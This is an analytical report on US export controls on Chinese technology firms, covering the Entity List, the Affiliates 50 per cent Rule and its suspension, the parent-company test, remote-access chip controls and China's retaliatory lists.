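A listed party can ask the committee in writing to remove or change its entry. It must show either that it has stopped the activity that led to the listing and is unlikely to resume it, or that it no longer poses a significant risk. The members vote under the same deadline, but they must all agree, so one agency can keep a company on the list against the wishes of the others unless they escalate the dispute. The company cannot use BIS's ordinary appeals procedure.

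Some companies get off the Entity List quickly. In November 2025 BIS removed a Chinese entity connected to Arrow Electronics, an American distributor of electronic components. The Chinese news outlet Caixin (2025) reported that the entity had received permission to resume normal business ten days after Arrow took action. A distributor with an American parent can change how it screens customers and has strong reasons to cooperate, but a chipmaker that BIS listed for its place in China's military supply chain would have to give up some of its business to get off the list, perhaps against its government's wishes.

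The committee also reviews the whole list every year, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. It checks whether the reasons for each listing still hold, whether the names and addresses are correct and whether any affiliates should be added or removed.

### Footnotes for goods made abroad

An ordinary entry covers only items already subject to US export law. For some parties, BIS adds a footnote that extends the entry to more foreign-made goods through a version of the foreign direct product rule.

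| Footnote | Parties it marks | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Huawei and its affiliates | Foreign goods made with specified US technology, software or equipment |
| 3 | Military buyers connected with Russia or Belarus | A similar rule for foreign goods |
| 4 | Mostly Chinese companies working on supercomputers and advanced computing | A similar rule for foreign goods, including chips |
| 5 | Chinese companies involved in making advanced chips | Foreign chipmaking equipment that contains US parts or chips made with US technology |

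BIS created footnote 5 in December 2024 to close a gap in its export controls. *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire 2025) explains that American toolmakers needed a licence to ship machines to certain listed fabs, but their foreign subsidiaries could still sell those fabs some equipment without one.

Sales are still possible under Footnote 5. Unless an entry says otherwise, BIS judges an application case by case if a foreign machine not covered by the rule does the same job. BIS presumably reasons that refusing an American company achieves little if a Dutch or Japanese company can legally make the sale. This policy also means that a gap in allied controls can loosen the American ones.

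### Other US lists

Several other US lists name Chinese technology companies, and news reports often call all of them "blacklists". Their legal effects are very different.

| List | Kept by | Main effect on a named party |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence for the items in its entry, often everything under US export law |
| Military End-User List | BIS | Suppliers need a licence for a narrower set of items |
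| Unverified List | BIS | Suppliers lose licence exceptions and must get a signed statement from the buyer for goods that need no licence |
| 1260H list | Pentagon | The Pentagon cannot give it contracts |
| Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list | Treasury | Americans must freeze its assets and avoid almost all dealings with it |

The same committee decides who is on the Entity List and the Military End-User List. The Military End-User List is not meant to be exhaustive, so an exporter who knows that an unlisted buyer serves the Chinese military still needs a licence for the items covered by that list's rules.

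The Unverified List names parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, often because an inspection did not take place. It serves partly as a warning, because BIS can move a party to the Entity List if the host government keeps blocking the inspection.

The 1260H list is named after a section of the defence act for 2021. In June 2026 it had 188 names, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*). The list does not restrict exports. Alibaba and Baidu reject the description "Chinese military companies", and the companies on the list worry about their reputations and about tougher sanctions later (Liu, 2026, *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms*).

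The Treasury's SDN list is the harshest, because it can cut a company off from dollar payments. It is poorly suited to most large chip companies because it would also hurt their foreign customers and banks. The lists can overlap. A March 2024 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) tightened export controls on parties the Treasury had already sanctioned.

### Huawei, listed in 2019

*Navigating the Chip War* (2023) dates the US policy of using chip chokepoints against China to May 2019, when BIS listed Huawei and dozens of its affiliates. McGuire starts a year earlier with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that nearly went out of business after BIS listed it. Huawei, which sold phones and telecoms networks worldwide, was a far larger target. BIS based its listing on criminal charges that the company had violated US sanctions on Iran, and applied a presumption of denial to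 license applications.

At first Huawei could still buy a great deal. A temporary licence allowed suppliers to support existing networks and phones. American chip companies could also ship many products from factories abroad without a licence, as long as the products stayed within the 25 per cent limit on US content. TSMC continued to make the processors that Huawei designed.

In May 2020, BIS extended its licence requirement for Huawei to foreign-made chips based on Huawei's designs. In August, it extended the requirement to almost any chip made with US technology or equipment if Huawei was involved in the deal. Without the August change, Huawei could have bought ready-made chips from another designer.

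In April 2023 BIS fined Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives, $300 million under this rule for supplying components to Huawei without a licence. Seagate had made them in Singapore and Malaysia, but BIS said that the factories used equipment covered by the rule.

Even so, Huawei kept some foreign suppliers. BIS reviewed licence applications case by case for foreign-made items used in networks and devices below 5G. Qualcomm obtained a licence for 4G phone chips, and Intel had one for laptop processors, until BIS revoked both in 2024. For about four years, Huawei could therefore buy good American processors for some products but could not have TSMC make its own best designs.

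### SMIC, listed in 2020

BIS listed SMIC in December 2020, citing the foundry's links to the Chinese military industry. It applied a presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and reviewed everything else case by case.

The word "uniquely" narrowed the restriction considerably, because many etching, deposition and cleaning machines can work on both older and newer generations of chip. SMIC could apply to buy them for its older production lines. It could therefore get much of the equipment an advanced fab needs, though not an EUV machine.

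In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released Commerce Department figures on licences for both companies' suppliers. The figures cover just over five months, from November 2020 to April 2021.

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Date of listing | May 2019 | December 2020 |
| Original licence policy | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial for items unique to the most advanced chips, case by case for the rest |
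| Special rule for foreign-made goods | Since May 2020 | For some SMIC companies since December 2024 |
| Licences approved, Nov 2020 to Apr 2021 | 113 | 188 |
| Value of those licences | $61 billion | $42 billion |
| Share of applications approved | 69% | More than 90% |

The values are upper limits on what suppliers could sell, and actual sales may have been much lower. Licences usually last several years, and a supplier may ask for permission to ship more than its customer ever orders. The approval rates are also hard to compare, because companies may not apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse.

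Still, the figures show that Entity List status is a poor guide to what a company can buy. BIS approved more than two-thirds of the applications for Huawei, even though the company was nominally under a presumption of denial. SMIC's more permissive terms helped China's chip industry more than the dollar figures indicate, because an etching machine can process wafers for years, while a phone chip goes into one phone.

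BIS later tightened the terms for SMIC's advanced fabs. According to McGuire, SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, has lost access to all US technology. But SMIC's subsidiaries in Suzhou, Tianjin and Hong Kong, and YMTC's subsidiary XMC, face softer licence policies than their parent companies and can still receive equipment.

### Why naming companies falls behind

Founding a company takes much less time than adding one to the Entity List. In October 2023 BIS listed Shanghai Biren Technology, a designer of AI chips, and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries. Biren then formed two more subsidiaries, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology. Kharon found both in Chinese corporate records, with chip design among their stated activities. A year and a half after the listing, neither was under any US restriction.

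BIS added the AI company Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, and about five weeks later Zhipu set up a wholly owned subsidiary. The subsidiary had paid-in capital of 450 million yuan ($63 million), works in the same field as Zhipu and shares some of its managers.

Kharon did not show that any of these subsidiaries had bought American technology for its parent, and companies create subsidiaries for many reasons. Kharon also has a commercial interest, because it sells the screening services that exporters would need if such subsidiaries became subject to controls. Still, a listed parent could order goods through an unlisted subsidiary. Passing the goods on to the parent would break the law, but BIS would have to discover the transfer before it could act. The Affiliates Rule, suspended until 10 January 2027, would automatically cover majority-owned subsidiaries like these.

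Fabs cause a similar problem on a larger scale. SMIC has built new ones in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that were not on the list when McGuire testified in November 2025. SMIC describes them as plants for 28-nanometre chips. McGuire says they are working on more advanced chips, but cites no evidence in the testimony. Some unlisted fabs with ties to Huawei are across the street from listed ones, so moving machines or spare parts between them would be easy.

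Other companies change their names. BIS added Tenco Technology to the list in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons, and had to amend the entry when Tenco took a new name in 2022 and again in 2024 (Koren and Spicher, 2026, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*). BIS can also list an address without naming a company, which helps when several suspicious buyers use the same office. If BIS suspects that a buyer is a front for a listed party, it can send suppliers licence letters, which bind only the recipients.

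All these measures depend on BIS acting often. Koren and Spicher found that it added names every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024. BIS made no additions between October 2025 and at least 12 November 2026, according to Shepardson (2026) in *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*. At the earlier pace, it would have added names about eleven times in that period.

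The pause was political. After Trump and Xi met in October 2025, Commerce stopped taking new export control measures that affected China. The administration held off listing CXMT, the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. A faster committee would not have ended the pause, because the president's trade policy required it.

The existing entries are still enforced. Six of the seven export enforcement actions that Koren and Spicher counted in the first half of 2026 involved Entity List violations. But enforcement against companies that BIS named years ago does not restrict their newer subsidiaries.

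### Naming companies or restricting a whole country

McGuire concludes that BIS should restrict exports of more equipment to all of China. One proposal would cover every machine that can process 300-millimetre wafers, the size used for all advanced chips. Another would apply countrywide the controls that now cover only certain Chinese fabs, including controls on all DUV lithography machines. An exporter would then have to identify the machine and its destination, which is much easier than finding out who is behind a new company in Shanghai.

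Such a rule would also stop harmless sales, because fabs use 300-millimetre machines to make chips for cars and household appliances as well as for AI. McGuire sees this as an advantage because it would also slow China's growth in older kinds of chip. A government that wants to limit only military or AI uses should see it as a drawback. Toolmakers would lose much more revenue than they do from a few listings, and more Chinese fabs would have a reason to avoid American machines.

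Listing requires evidence about a particular company and does not restrict other customers. In principle, it also gives the company a reason to change its behaviour, because BIS can remove it from the list. That incentive is weak for a company like SMIC, because every agency on the committee would have to agree to its removal, which is unlikely. Governments can also trade individual listings in negotiations more easily than a general rule, though the long pause since 2025 shows that this can undermine the list.

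A country-wide rule suits lithography machines, which are large and come from very few sellers. Naming individual buyers makes more sense for common electronic parts, since thousands of distributors sell them and most buyers are harmless. McGuire favors using both methods, and wants BIS to list every affiliate of China's leading chipmakers and toolmakers.

A country-wide rule can have the same weakness as a list if buyers move abroad. In November 2026, BIS responded by requiring licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent. Morrison Foerster says BIS chose these countries because of the risk of diversion. The rule covers a Singapore company like Megaspeed even if BIS never puts it on the Entity List. It also burdens every honest data-centre operator in the five countries that is not exempt.

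### China's lists of American companies

China has built similar lists since 2019. It can ban foreign companies on its Unreliable Entity List from trading with China and from making new investments there. Its export control list is narrower and covers sales of dual-use goods, which China bans to listed companies. In April 2025, during the tariff conflict with the United States, China put 11 American companies on the first list and 16 on the second.

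Both sets of measures are now suspended. On 9 November 2026 the commerce ministry extended the suspension for the 11 companies by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). It did the same for the other 16, for which the suspension replaced a ban on dual-use exports with a licensing requirement. Exporters must still apply to the ministry before shipping these goods to them, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains.

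China added ten more American companies to its export control list on 22 June 2026. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) names Aveox, Red Cat Holdings, Teal Drones, IMSAR, Jaia Robotics, Ball Aerospace, Oshkosh Defense, L3Harris Maritime Services, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The Chinese government called them military-linked and said it was responding to the Pentagon's expanded 1260H list. *China adds 10 US firms to export control list* (Tao and Qi, 2026) reports that China also barred 46 American companies from government procurement that day. This ban resembles the main legal effect of the Pentagon's list.

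Most of the ten companies make drones or other defence equipment, but MP Materials and USA Rare Earth are building an American supply of rare earths and magnets. Denying them Chinese dual-use goods could slow the effort to escape China's control over minerals, much as US limits on chipmaking components slow Chinese toolmakers. The ministry did not give this as a reason for the ban. It can approve exports in cases of special need, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026).

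### The legal dispute over reach

Chinese legal scholars object more to the Entity List's effect on companies outside the United States than to the list itself. *US Export Controls, Extraterritorial Application of Law* (Shi and He, 2026), by two jurists at Peking University, argues that US law gives goods a kind of nationality, because a product made with American technology remains under US authority wherever it goes and whoever owns it. They find this hard to reconcile with international law, which expects a genuine connection between a state and the conduct it regulates.

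Shi and He use the Seagate case to illustrate the problem, but Seagate runs much of its business from California, so the United States has a clear claim to regulate it. The objection is stronger for TSMC's work for Huawei, where the main connection to the United States was American machines, many of which TSMC had bought before the Huawei rule existed. Defenders of the rule can reply that a country may set conditions on the use of its technology, and that foreign companies remain free to use other machines. In practice, companies that make advanced chips can rarely do without the American ones.

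Shi and He advise Chinese companies to use the American removal procedure and also to sue in China. Chinese law allows companies to seek damages or an injunction against those who carry out foreign restrictions, so a supplier could face a fine in the United States for selling to a listed company and a lawsuit in China for refusing.

They recommend clearer Chinese rules of origin, which would make it easier for China to apply its own export controls to goods abroad. The June 2026 order already prohibits people and companies in any country from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the ten American firms.

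## Restrictions that follow ownership: the 50 per cent rule and the parent-company test

The Chinese AI company Zhipu set up a subsidiary five weeks after BIS listed Zhipu, and the subsidiary could buy American goods like any other unlisted Chinese company. BIS has two ways to close this gap without naming each subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, a 50 per cent rule, extends a listed party's restrictions to companies in which it owns at least half. The parent-company test, which applies to advanced chips, requires a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China or certain other countries, even if no company in the group is listed. BIS has suspended the Affiliates Rule, but the parent-company test is in force and now covers more transactions than at first.

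### Subsidiaries before September 2025

An Entity List entry used to cover the listed company and any part of it that was not "legally distinct". BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a branch counted as the listed company even if it traded under another name, but a subsidiary with its own legal existence did not. Suppliers could sell to such a subsidiary unless BIS had listed it separately or they knew that the goods were for its parent.

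Entries also stopped at national borders. If BIS had listed a company in China, the entry did not cover its sales office in Malaysia, even though the office was legally part of the same company. Only three entries on the list applied worldwide.

BIS responded by adding subsidiaries to the list one at a time, which took a lot of work. On 29 September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which took effect the same day, before public comment. The rule extended every entry to all foreign countries and to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by listed parties.

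### The Treasury's model

BIS took the threshold from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which keeps the SDN list. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties together own 50 per cent or more of it, directly or through other companies, even if the company itself is not on the list.

BIS had a practical reason to copy this rule, since exporters already look for sanctioned owners with 50 per cent or more and could use the same checks for the Entity List. A different threshold, such as 25 per cent, would have required a separate check. BIS still asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

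The 50 per cent threshold suits the Treasury's purpose better than BIS's. The Treasury wants to freeze property, and a person who owns half of a company has a claim to half of its value. BIS wants to stop goods from reaching a listed party, so it matters whether that party has enough control to make the company hand them over. Owning half the shares usually brings a good deal of control, but a smaller stake can too, and a passive investor with half the shares may have very little.

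### How to count the shares

To apply the Affiliates Rule, an exporter adds up the stakes in a company that belong to listed parties. If they come to at least 50 per cent, the rule covers the company. From then on, the exporter treats that company like a listed party when checking the next company down:

counted share = stakes of listed parties + stakes of companies already covered

A covered company's stake in another company counts in full, no matter how little of the covered company a listed party ultimately owns. The table shows how this works for six companies, of which only A and E are listed. The last column gives the listed parties' economic stake, which is the share of each company's profits that would reach them through the chain of ownership.

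| Company | Shareholders that matter | Counted share | Covered? | Economic stake of listed parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A holds 50% | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| C | B holds 50% | 50% | Yes | 25% |
| D | A and E hold 25% each | 50% | Yes | 50% |
| F | A holds 40% | 40% | No | 40% |
| G | F holds 100% | 0% | No | 40% |
| H | A and B hold 25% each | 50% | Yes | 37.5% |

Listed party A owns half of B, which owns half of C. The rule therefore covers C, although A's economic stake in it is only 25 per cent. A also has 40 per cent of F and, through F, 40 per cent of G. The rule covers neither, because A's stake in F is below the threshold and F's shares in G therefore don't count.

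In a longer chain where each company owns exactly half of the next, the fourth company below A is covered even though A's economic stake in it is only 6.25 per cent. This is reasonable if half the shares bring control, since A can then direct B and B can direct C. That assumption is weakest near the threshold. A may easily run F with a 40 per cent stake if thousands of small investors hold the rest, but the rule does not cover F. It does cover a company that A owns equally with a Western partner, even if the partner manages it.

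The rule adds together the stakes held by parties on three lists. If a company on the Entity List owns 30 per cent of a buyer and one on the Military End-User List owns another 20 per cent, the rule covers the buyer. The third is the SDN list, whose parties count if the Treasury listed them under certain sanctions programmes. BIS left out the Unverified List because a failed inspection of one company is no evidence against its subsidiaries.

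The restrictions extend only down the chain of ownership, so they do not reach a listed company's owner or that owner's other subsidiaries. A listing for the memory maker SwaySure, for example, does not cover its sister company SiCarrier, because neither owns the other. Companies in the United States are exempt even if a listed party owns them outright.

### When the owners face different restrictions

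When a covered company has several listed owners with different entries, BIS applies the strictest terms that any of them faces. In the agency's example, one owner holds 35 per cent and faces a licence requirement for everything under US export law, with a presumption of denial. Another holds 15 per cent and faces a licence requirement only for goods on BIS's list of specifically controlled items, with case-by-case review. Suppliers have to treat the company as they would the first owner.

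The result is the same if the two owners swap stakes. By the same logic, a listed shareholder with 1 per cent could determine how BIS treats a company, as long as other listed parties bring the total to 50 per cent. The rule prevents a company under severe restrictions from using a partner with a milder entry to avoid them, but it may also deter companies with mild entries from partnering with more restricted ones.

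When a company inherits restrictions from more than one listed owner, each owner's restrictions on foreign-made goods apply to it. BIS gives the example of a company with two listed owners, one with the footnote for Huawei and its affiliates and the other with the footnote for Russian military buyers. Each footnote brings a different range of foreign-made goods under US law, and both ranges apply to the company, so it can face wider controls than either owner.

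A company can use a licence exception only if all its listed owners qualify for it. JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station, can receive certain goods under an exception for government cooperation. A company that Integral half owns can also receive them, unless that company has another listed owner that is ineligible.

A covered company can ask the End-User Review Committee to exclude it from its owner's entry by arguing that it is unlikely to pass goods on. The committee must agree unanimously, as it must for removals from the list.

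### How many companies the rule would cover

WireScreen (2025), a firm that sells data on Chinese companies and their owners, counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities that fell under the Affiliates Rule. About 1,300 Chinese parties were on the Entity List at the time, so the rule seemed to expand the list's reach more than fifteenfold. WireScreen has an interest in reporting a high number, because exporters who cannot check 20,000 companies themselves may pay for its data.

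The total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration and so can no longer buy anything. It also seems to include subsidiaries of parties on the other two lists. WireScreen's announcement does not give a separate total for active companies, but it says about a third of the companies on the Entity List have at least one active subsidiary above the threshold. If that proportion holds for the 1,300 Chinese parties, about 430 of them have such subsidiaries. Large state-owned groups can have dozens each, so the number of active subsidiaries could plausibly be in the thousands.

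BIS expected the rule to bring in only 245 more licence applications a year, or about one for every 80 entities in WireScreen's count. Both numbers can be right, because many subsidiaries never buy anything covered by US export law, and where BIS presumes denial, a supplier may drop the customer without applying. Most of the rule's effect would then be lost sales, which would not appear in licence figures.

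### Suspended in the truce with China

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended all of it from 10 November 2025, including the extension of entries to other countries, so the restrictions also stopped applying to a listed company's foreign sales office. The best-known company affected by the rule was Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a listed Chinese owner.

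The rule never fully applied to some companies. BIS had issued a temporary licence for the first 60 days, which covered deliveries in a group of friendly countries. It also covered joint ventures with partners from the United States or those countries. The suspension came before the 60 days ended.

The suspension was part of the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, although BIS's notice does not mention China. On 23 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would last until 10 January 2027, as *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. Six weeks later, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension to the same day, again without giving a reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) and Ma's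 *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026), published in the state-run Global Times, both treat the extension as part of the truce. Ma's article mentions it alongside China's own extensions.

An ownership rule is convenient in such negotiations because a single decision restricts or frees thousands of companies. The committee must find that a company has become harmless before taking it off the Entity List, but the suspension freed every covered subsidiary without any such finding. BIS also set a date for the rule to return automatically unless Washington acted again, which gave China a reason to keep its side of the deal.

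The same convenience weakens the case for the rule. BIS justified the rule by saying that the old standard did not protect national security well enough, then returned to that standard six weeks later. Listed companies have since had more than a year to sell their stakes in subsidiaries down to below 50 per cent, or to stock up through those subsidiaries. It is not known how many have done so. Exporters have to be ready for the rule because it may return in January.

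It is also doubtful whether the United States gained much in exchange. China announced its wider rare-earth controls on 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule. If China was retaliating against the rule, Washington gave it up to undo that retaliation and ended up roughly where it had started. But China had been building up its mineral controls since 2023 and may have planned the October measures anyway. In that case the rule gave American negotiators something to offer in return.

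### China's 50 per cent clause

China's rare-earth controls also had an ownership clause. Officials were in principle to refuse export licences for companies on China's export control list or watch list, and for subsidiaries and branches in which those companies held 50 per cent or more. Because the controls also covered foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a Japanese magnet maker might have had to find out who owned its American customer.

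China's clause was narrower than the American rule because it applied only to rare-earth items, not everything a listed company might buy. It also did not specify how to add up the stakes of several listed owners. China has suspended the clause, along with the rest of the October controls, until the day the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ends.

The Chinese government chose the American threshold, which made its clause harder for Washington to criticise. Multinationals could also apply the clause more easily because they already had staff and software to search for owners holding 50 per cent. If both rules return, a company with one shareholder on the American list and another on the Chinese list could face restrictions from both governments.

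### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

The parent-company test depends on where a company is headquartered rather than on a list of names. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced it, with effect from 17 November 2023. Before then, a Chinese company could avoid the controls on AI chips by having the chips delivered to a subsidiary in a country where no licence was needed. Since then, wherever the subsidiary is, the supplier has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong.

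The test also limits who may use certain licence exceptions. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), a December 2024 exception lets companies ship some high-bandwidth memory directly to a packaging site without a licence. The company must have its headquarters in the United States or a friendly country, and its ultimate parent must not be in China or another embargoed country. A Chinese-owned supplier in South Korea cannot use the exception, even for a chip that a Korean-owned supplier can ship without a licence.

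A parent company's location can also make a buyer eligible for an exception. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes a January 2025 exception for advanced chips going to companies that were located in allied countries and also had their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The exception was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in its last days.

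That system caused confusion about the parent-company test. BIS had moved the test into the AI Diffusion Rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Exporters could not be sure whether they still needed a licence to sell AI chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary, for example.

BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It explained that the licence requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and so had applied all along. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the requirement also covers products that contain the chips, which matters because data centres buy most accelerators as part of a server.

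Not all exporters had read the law that way. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the May 2025 announcement as an opening and notes that nobody knows how many chips went through it. BIS did not make data centres switch off chips they already had, or stop suppliers from servicing those chips. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that trade lawyers thought the guidance changed little.

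### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese technology companies could also use advanced chips abroad by renting them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that providing computing power over a network was not an export. The agency confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company needed a licence to have Nvidia's best chips delivered to its Malaysian subsidiary, but it could train a model on the same chips in a Malaysian-owned data centre.

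BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026 by applying the parent-company test to the data centre's customers. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced AI chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. BIS decides on applications case by case.

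Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure that BIS also uses for individual chips. An H100 scores about 15,800 points and an H20 scores 2,368:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 5,070 H20s

Companies train leading AI models on tens of thousands of chips or more, so the threshold is low enough to cover any serious training project. A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred H100s for smaller jobs.

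BIS counts data centres together if they are linked to share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot avoid the control by dividing the chips among several buildings. But a customer who rented a little from each of several unconnected operators might stay below the threshold at all of them. The customer would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but could run many copies of a finished model.

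The control also applies if a data centre later changes its customers. An operator that bought its chips for Malaysian banks needs a licence before it rents a significant number of them to a Chinese AI company. Operators that already had such Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt because BIS does not regard them as an equal threat to security. Operators may find it hard to know whether a customer uses their chips only for recommender systems.

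According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the control and directed the agency to issue it. That is unusual for an export control. It came ten days after BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, so the truce did not stop Washington from tightening ownership restrictions on AI chips. Ma cites Chinese experts who had just urged the United States to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

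### What each test misses

The Affiliates Rule and the parent-company test differ in which goods they cover and in which buyers. The Affiliates Rule can restrict everything a listed owner's entry covers, down to ordinary electronic parts, but somebody in the chain of ownership has to be on a list. The parent-company test covers only advanced chips and products that contain them, but it applies to every Chinese group. This table compares the two for several possible buyers in Japan, assuming that the Affiliates Rule is in force:

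| Japanese buyer | Affiliates Rule | Parent-company test |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary of a listed Chinese company | Covered | Covered |
| Wholly owned subsidiary of an unlisted Chinese company | Not covered | Covered |
| Wholly owned subsidiary of a listed Turkish company | Covered | Not covered |
| Company in which a listed Chinese shareholder has 40% and picks the managers | Not covered, but a warning sign | Depends on whether the shareholder counts as the parent |
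| Company whose only owner is the brother of a listed Chinese businessman, and lives in Japan | Not covered | Not covered |

Minority control is the most obvious gap in a 50 per cent rule. A shareholder with 40 per cent may be able to appoint the board, or may hold shares with extra votes. BIS calls a large minority stake or an overlap between two boards a "red flag", which means the exporter has to investigate before shipping. If the exporter finds no sign that the goods will go to the listed shareholder, the sale needs no licence on account of ownership. BIS can add the company to the Entity List by name, but that means listing companies one by one again.

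In principle, a test based on the ultimate parent works better when a minority shareholder controls a company, because it depends on who is at the top of the group rather than on a sum of percentages. In practice, somebody has to decide who the ultimate parent is, and the answer may not be obvious if a Chinese and a Japanese group each own half of the company. Under the 50 per cent rule, that company is clearly restricted if the Chinese group is on the list.

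The 50 per cent rule is particularly weak against share transfers. Suppose a listed businessman owns 60 per cent of a company and gives 11 per cent to his sister. His stake falls to 49 per cent, so the rule no longer covers the company. His sister's shares don't count because she is not listed, even if she always votes as he wishes. He could also transfer the shares to a business partner or a former employee. If the transfer is a sham and he remains the real owner, the company is still covered, but a supplier checking the share register would see only his sister's name against those shares.

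Such a transfer does not affect the parent-company test as long as the group's top company stays in China. A group can escape this test by moving its headquarters, which is much easier for a start-up with 50 employees than for a state-owned chipmaker. A businessman can also set up a company in Japan that has no parent and use it to buy chips for Chinese users. The data-centre control covers part of this gap, because it applies to whoever uses the computing power. But the customer who signs the rental contract can also be a front.

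Both tests also restrict companies that pose little danger. The 50 per cent rule covers subsidiaries that have never dealt in sensitive goods, and the parent-company test applies equally to a Chinese video game maker and a Chinese military contractor. BIS can correct for this through licences and exclusions, but it then has to decide on each company individually, which the ownership rules were supposed to avoid.

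## Ownership disclosure: how exporters and governments learn who owns a company

The 50 per cent rule and the parent-company test work only if a supplier can find out who owns its customer. The share register shows only the legal owner, the person or company that holds the shares on paper. The beneficial owner is the person who in fact owns or controls the company. If a listed businessman puts shares in his sister's name but keeps the profits, she is the legal owner and he is the beneficial owner. A controller is anyone who can direct the company, for example by appointing most of its board, and may own no shares.

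Most disclosure laws aim to stop money laundering, so they require disclosure of the individual at the top of a chain of companies. An exporter applying the 50 per cent rule also needs to know which companies are in between, because any of them could be on a list.

### The owners of Ningbo Masijie

An American supplier that received an order from Ningbo Masijie Technology, a Chinese maker of software and electronic equipment, would not find the company on the Entity List. Its main shareholder, Shanghai Suochen Digital Technology, which owns 55 per cent, is not listed either. But Shanghai Suochen Information Technology, which makes engineering software, owns all of Suochen Digital. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed this parent company in September 2025 for developing software for China's military industry, and named only one of its subsidiaries, Hong Kong DEMX.

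Kharon traced this chain soon after the Affiliates Rule came out, but Shanghai Suochen had already published most of it in a stock exchange filing, *Announcement on the Acquisition of 55% of Ningbo Masijie* (2024, in Chinese). The filing lists every shareholder's stake before and after the purchase and names the ten people behind a partnership that holds some of the shares. Suochen Digital could also choose three of Masijie's five directors, so it became the controller as well as the majority owner.

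The filing also reveals another listed owner. Changsha Jingjia Microelectronics, which held 12 per cent of Masijie, was the first Chinese maker of graphics processors on the Entity List, according to Caixin's *U.S. Blacklists 34 More Chinese Entities for Alleged Support to Iran* (2021). The notice in the Federal Register (2021) gives its support for China's military modernisation as the reason. Masijie's status changed several times in a year:

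| Period | Listed parties' stake in Masijie | Did ownership restrict sales to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Before Suochen took control in January 2025 | 12% (Jingjia) | No |
| January to 11 September 2025 | 12% (Suochen was not yet listed) | No |
| 12 to 28 September 2025 | 67% (Suochen and Jingjia) | No, because Masijie was legally distinct from both |
| 29 September to 9 November 2025 | 67% | Yes, under the Affiliates Rule |
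| Since 10 November 2025 | 67% | No, while the rule is suspended |

The 67 per cent figure is based on the assumption that Jingjia kept its stake. Masijie's registered capital has since risen by two-thirds, which could have changed the minority holdings. Suochen's annual report does not list those holdings, so an exporter would have to find them in another source.

Suochen's *2025 Annual Report* (2026, in Chinese) lists 24 subsidiaries, each at least 51 per cent owned by Suochen. One is Hong Kong DEMX, which the report lists under a different name, and another is in the United States and therefore exempt from the Affiliates Rule. The rule would cover the other 22. Nine of those 22 joined the group after BIS listed Suochen, so a list of subsidiaries from September 2025 would have been badly out of date by the end of the year.

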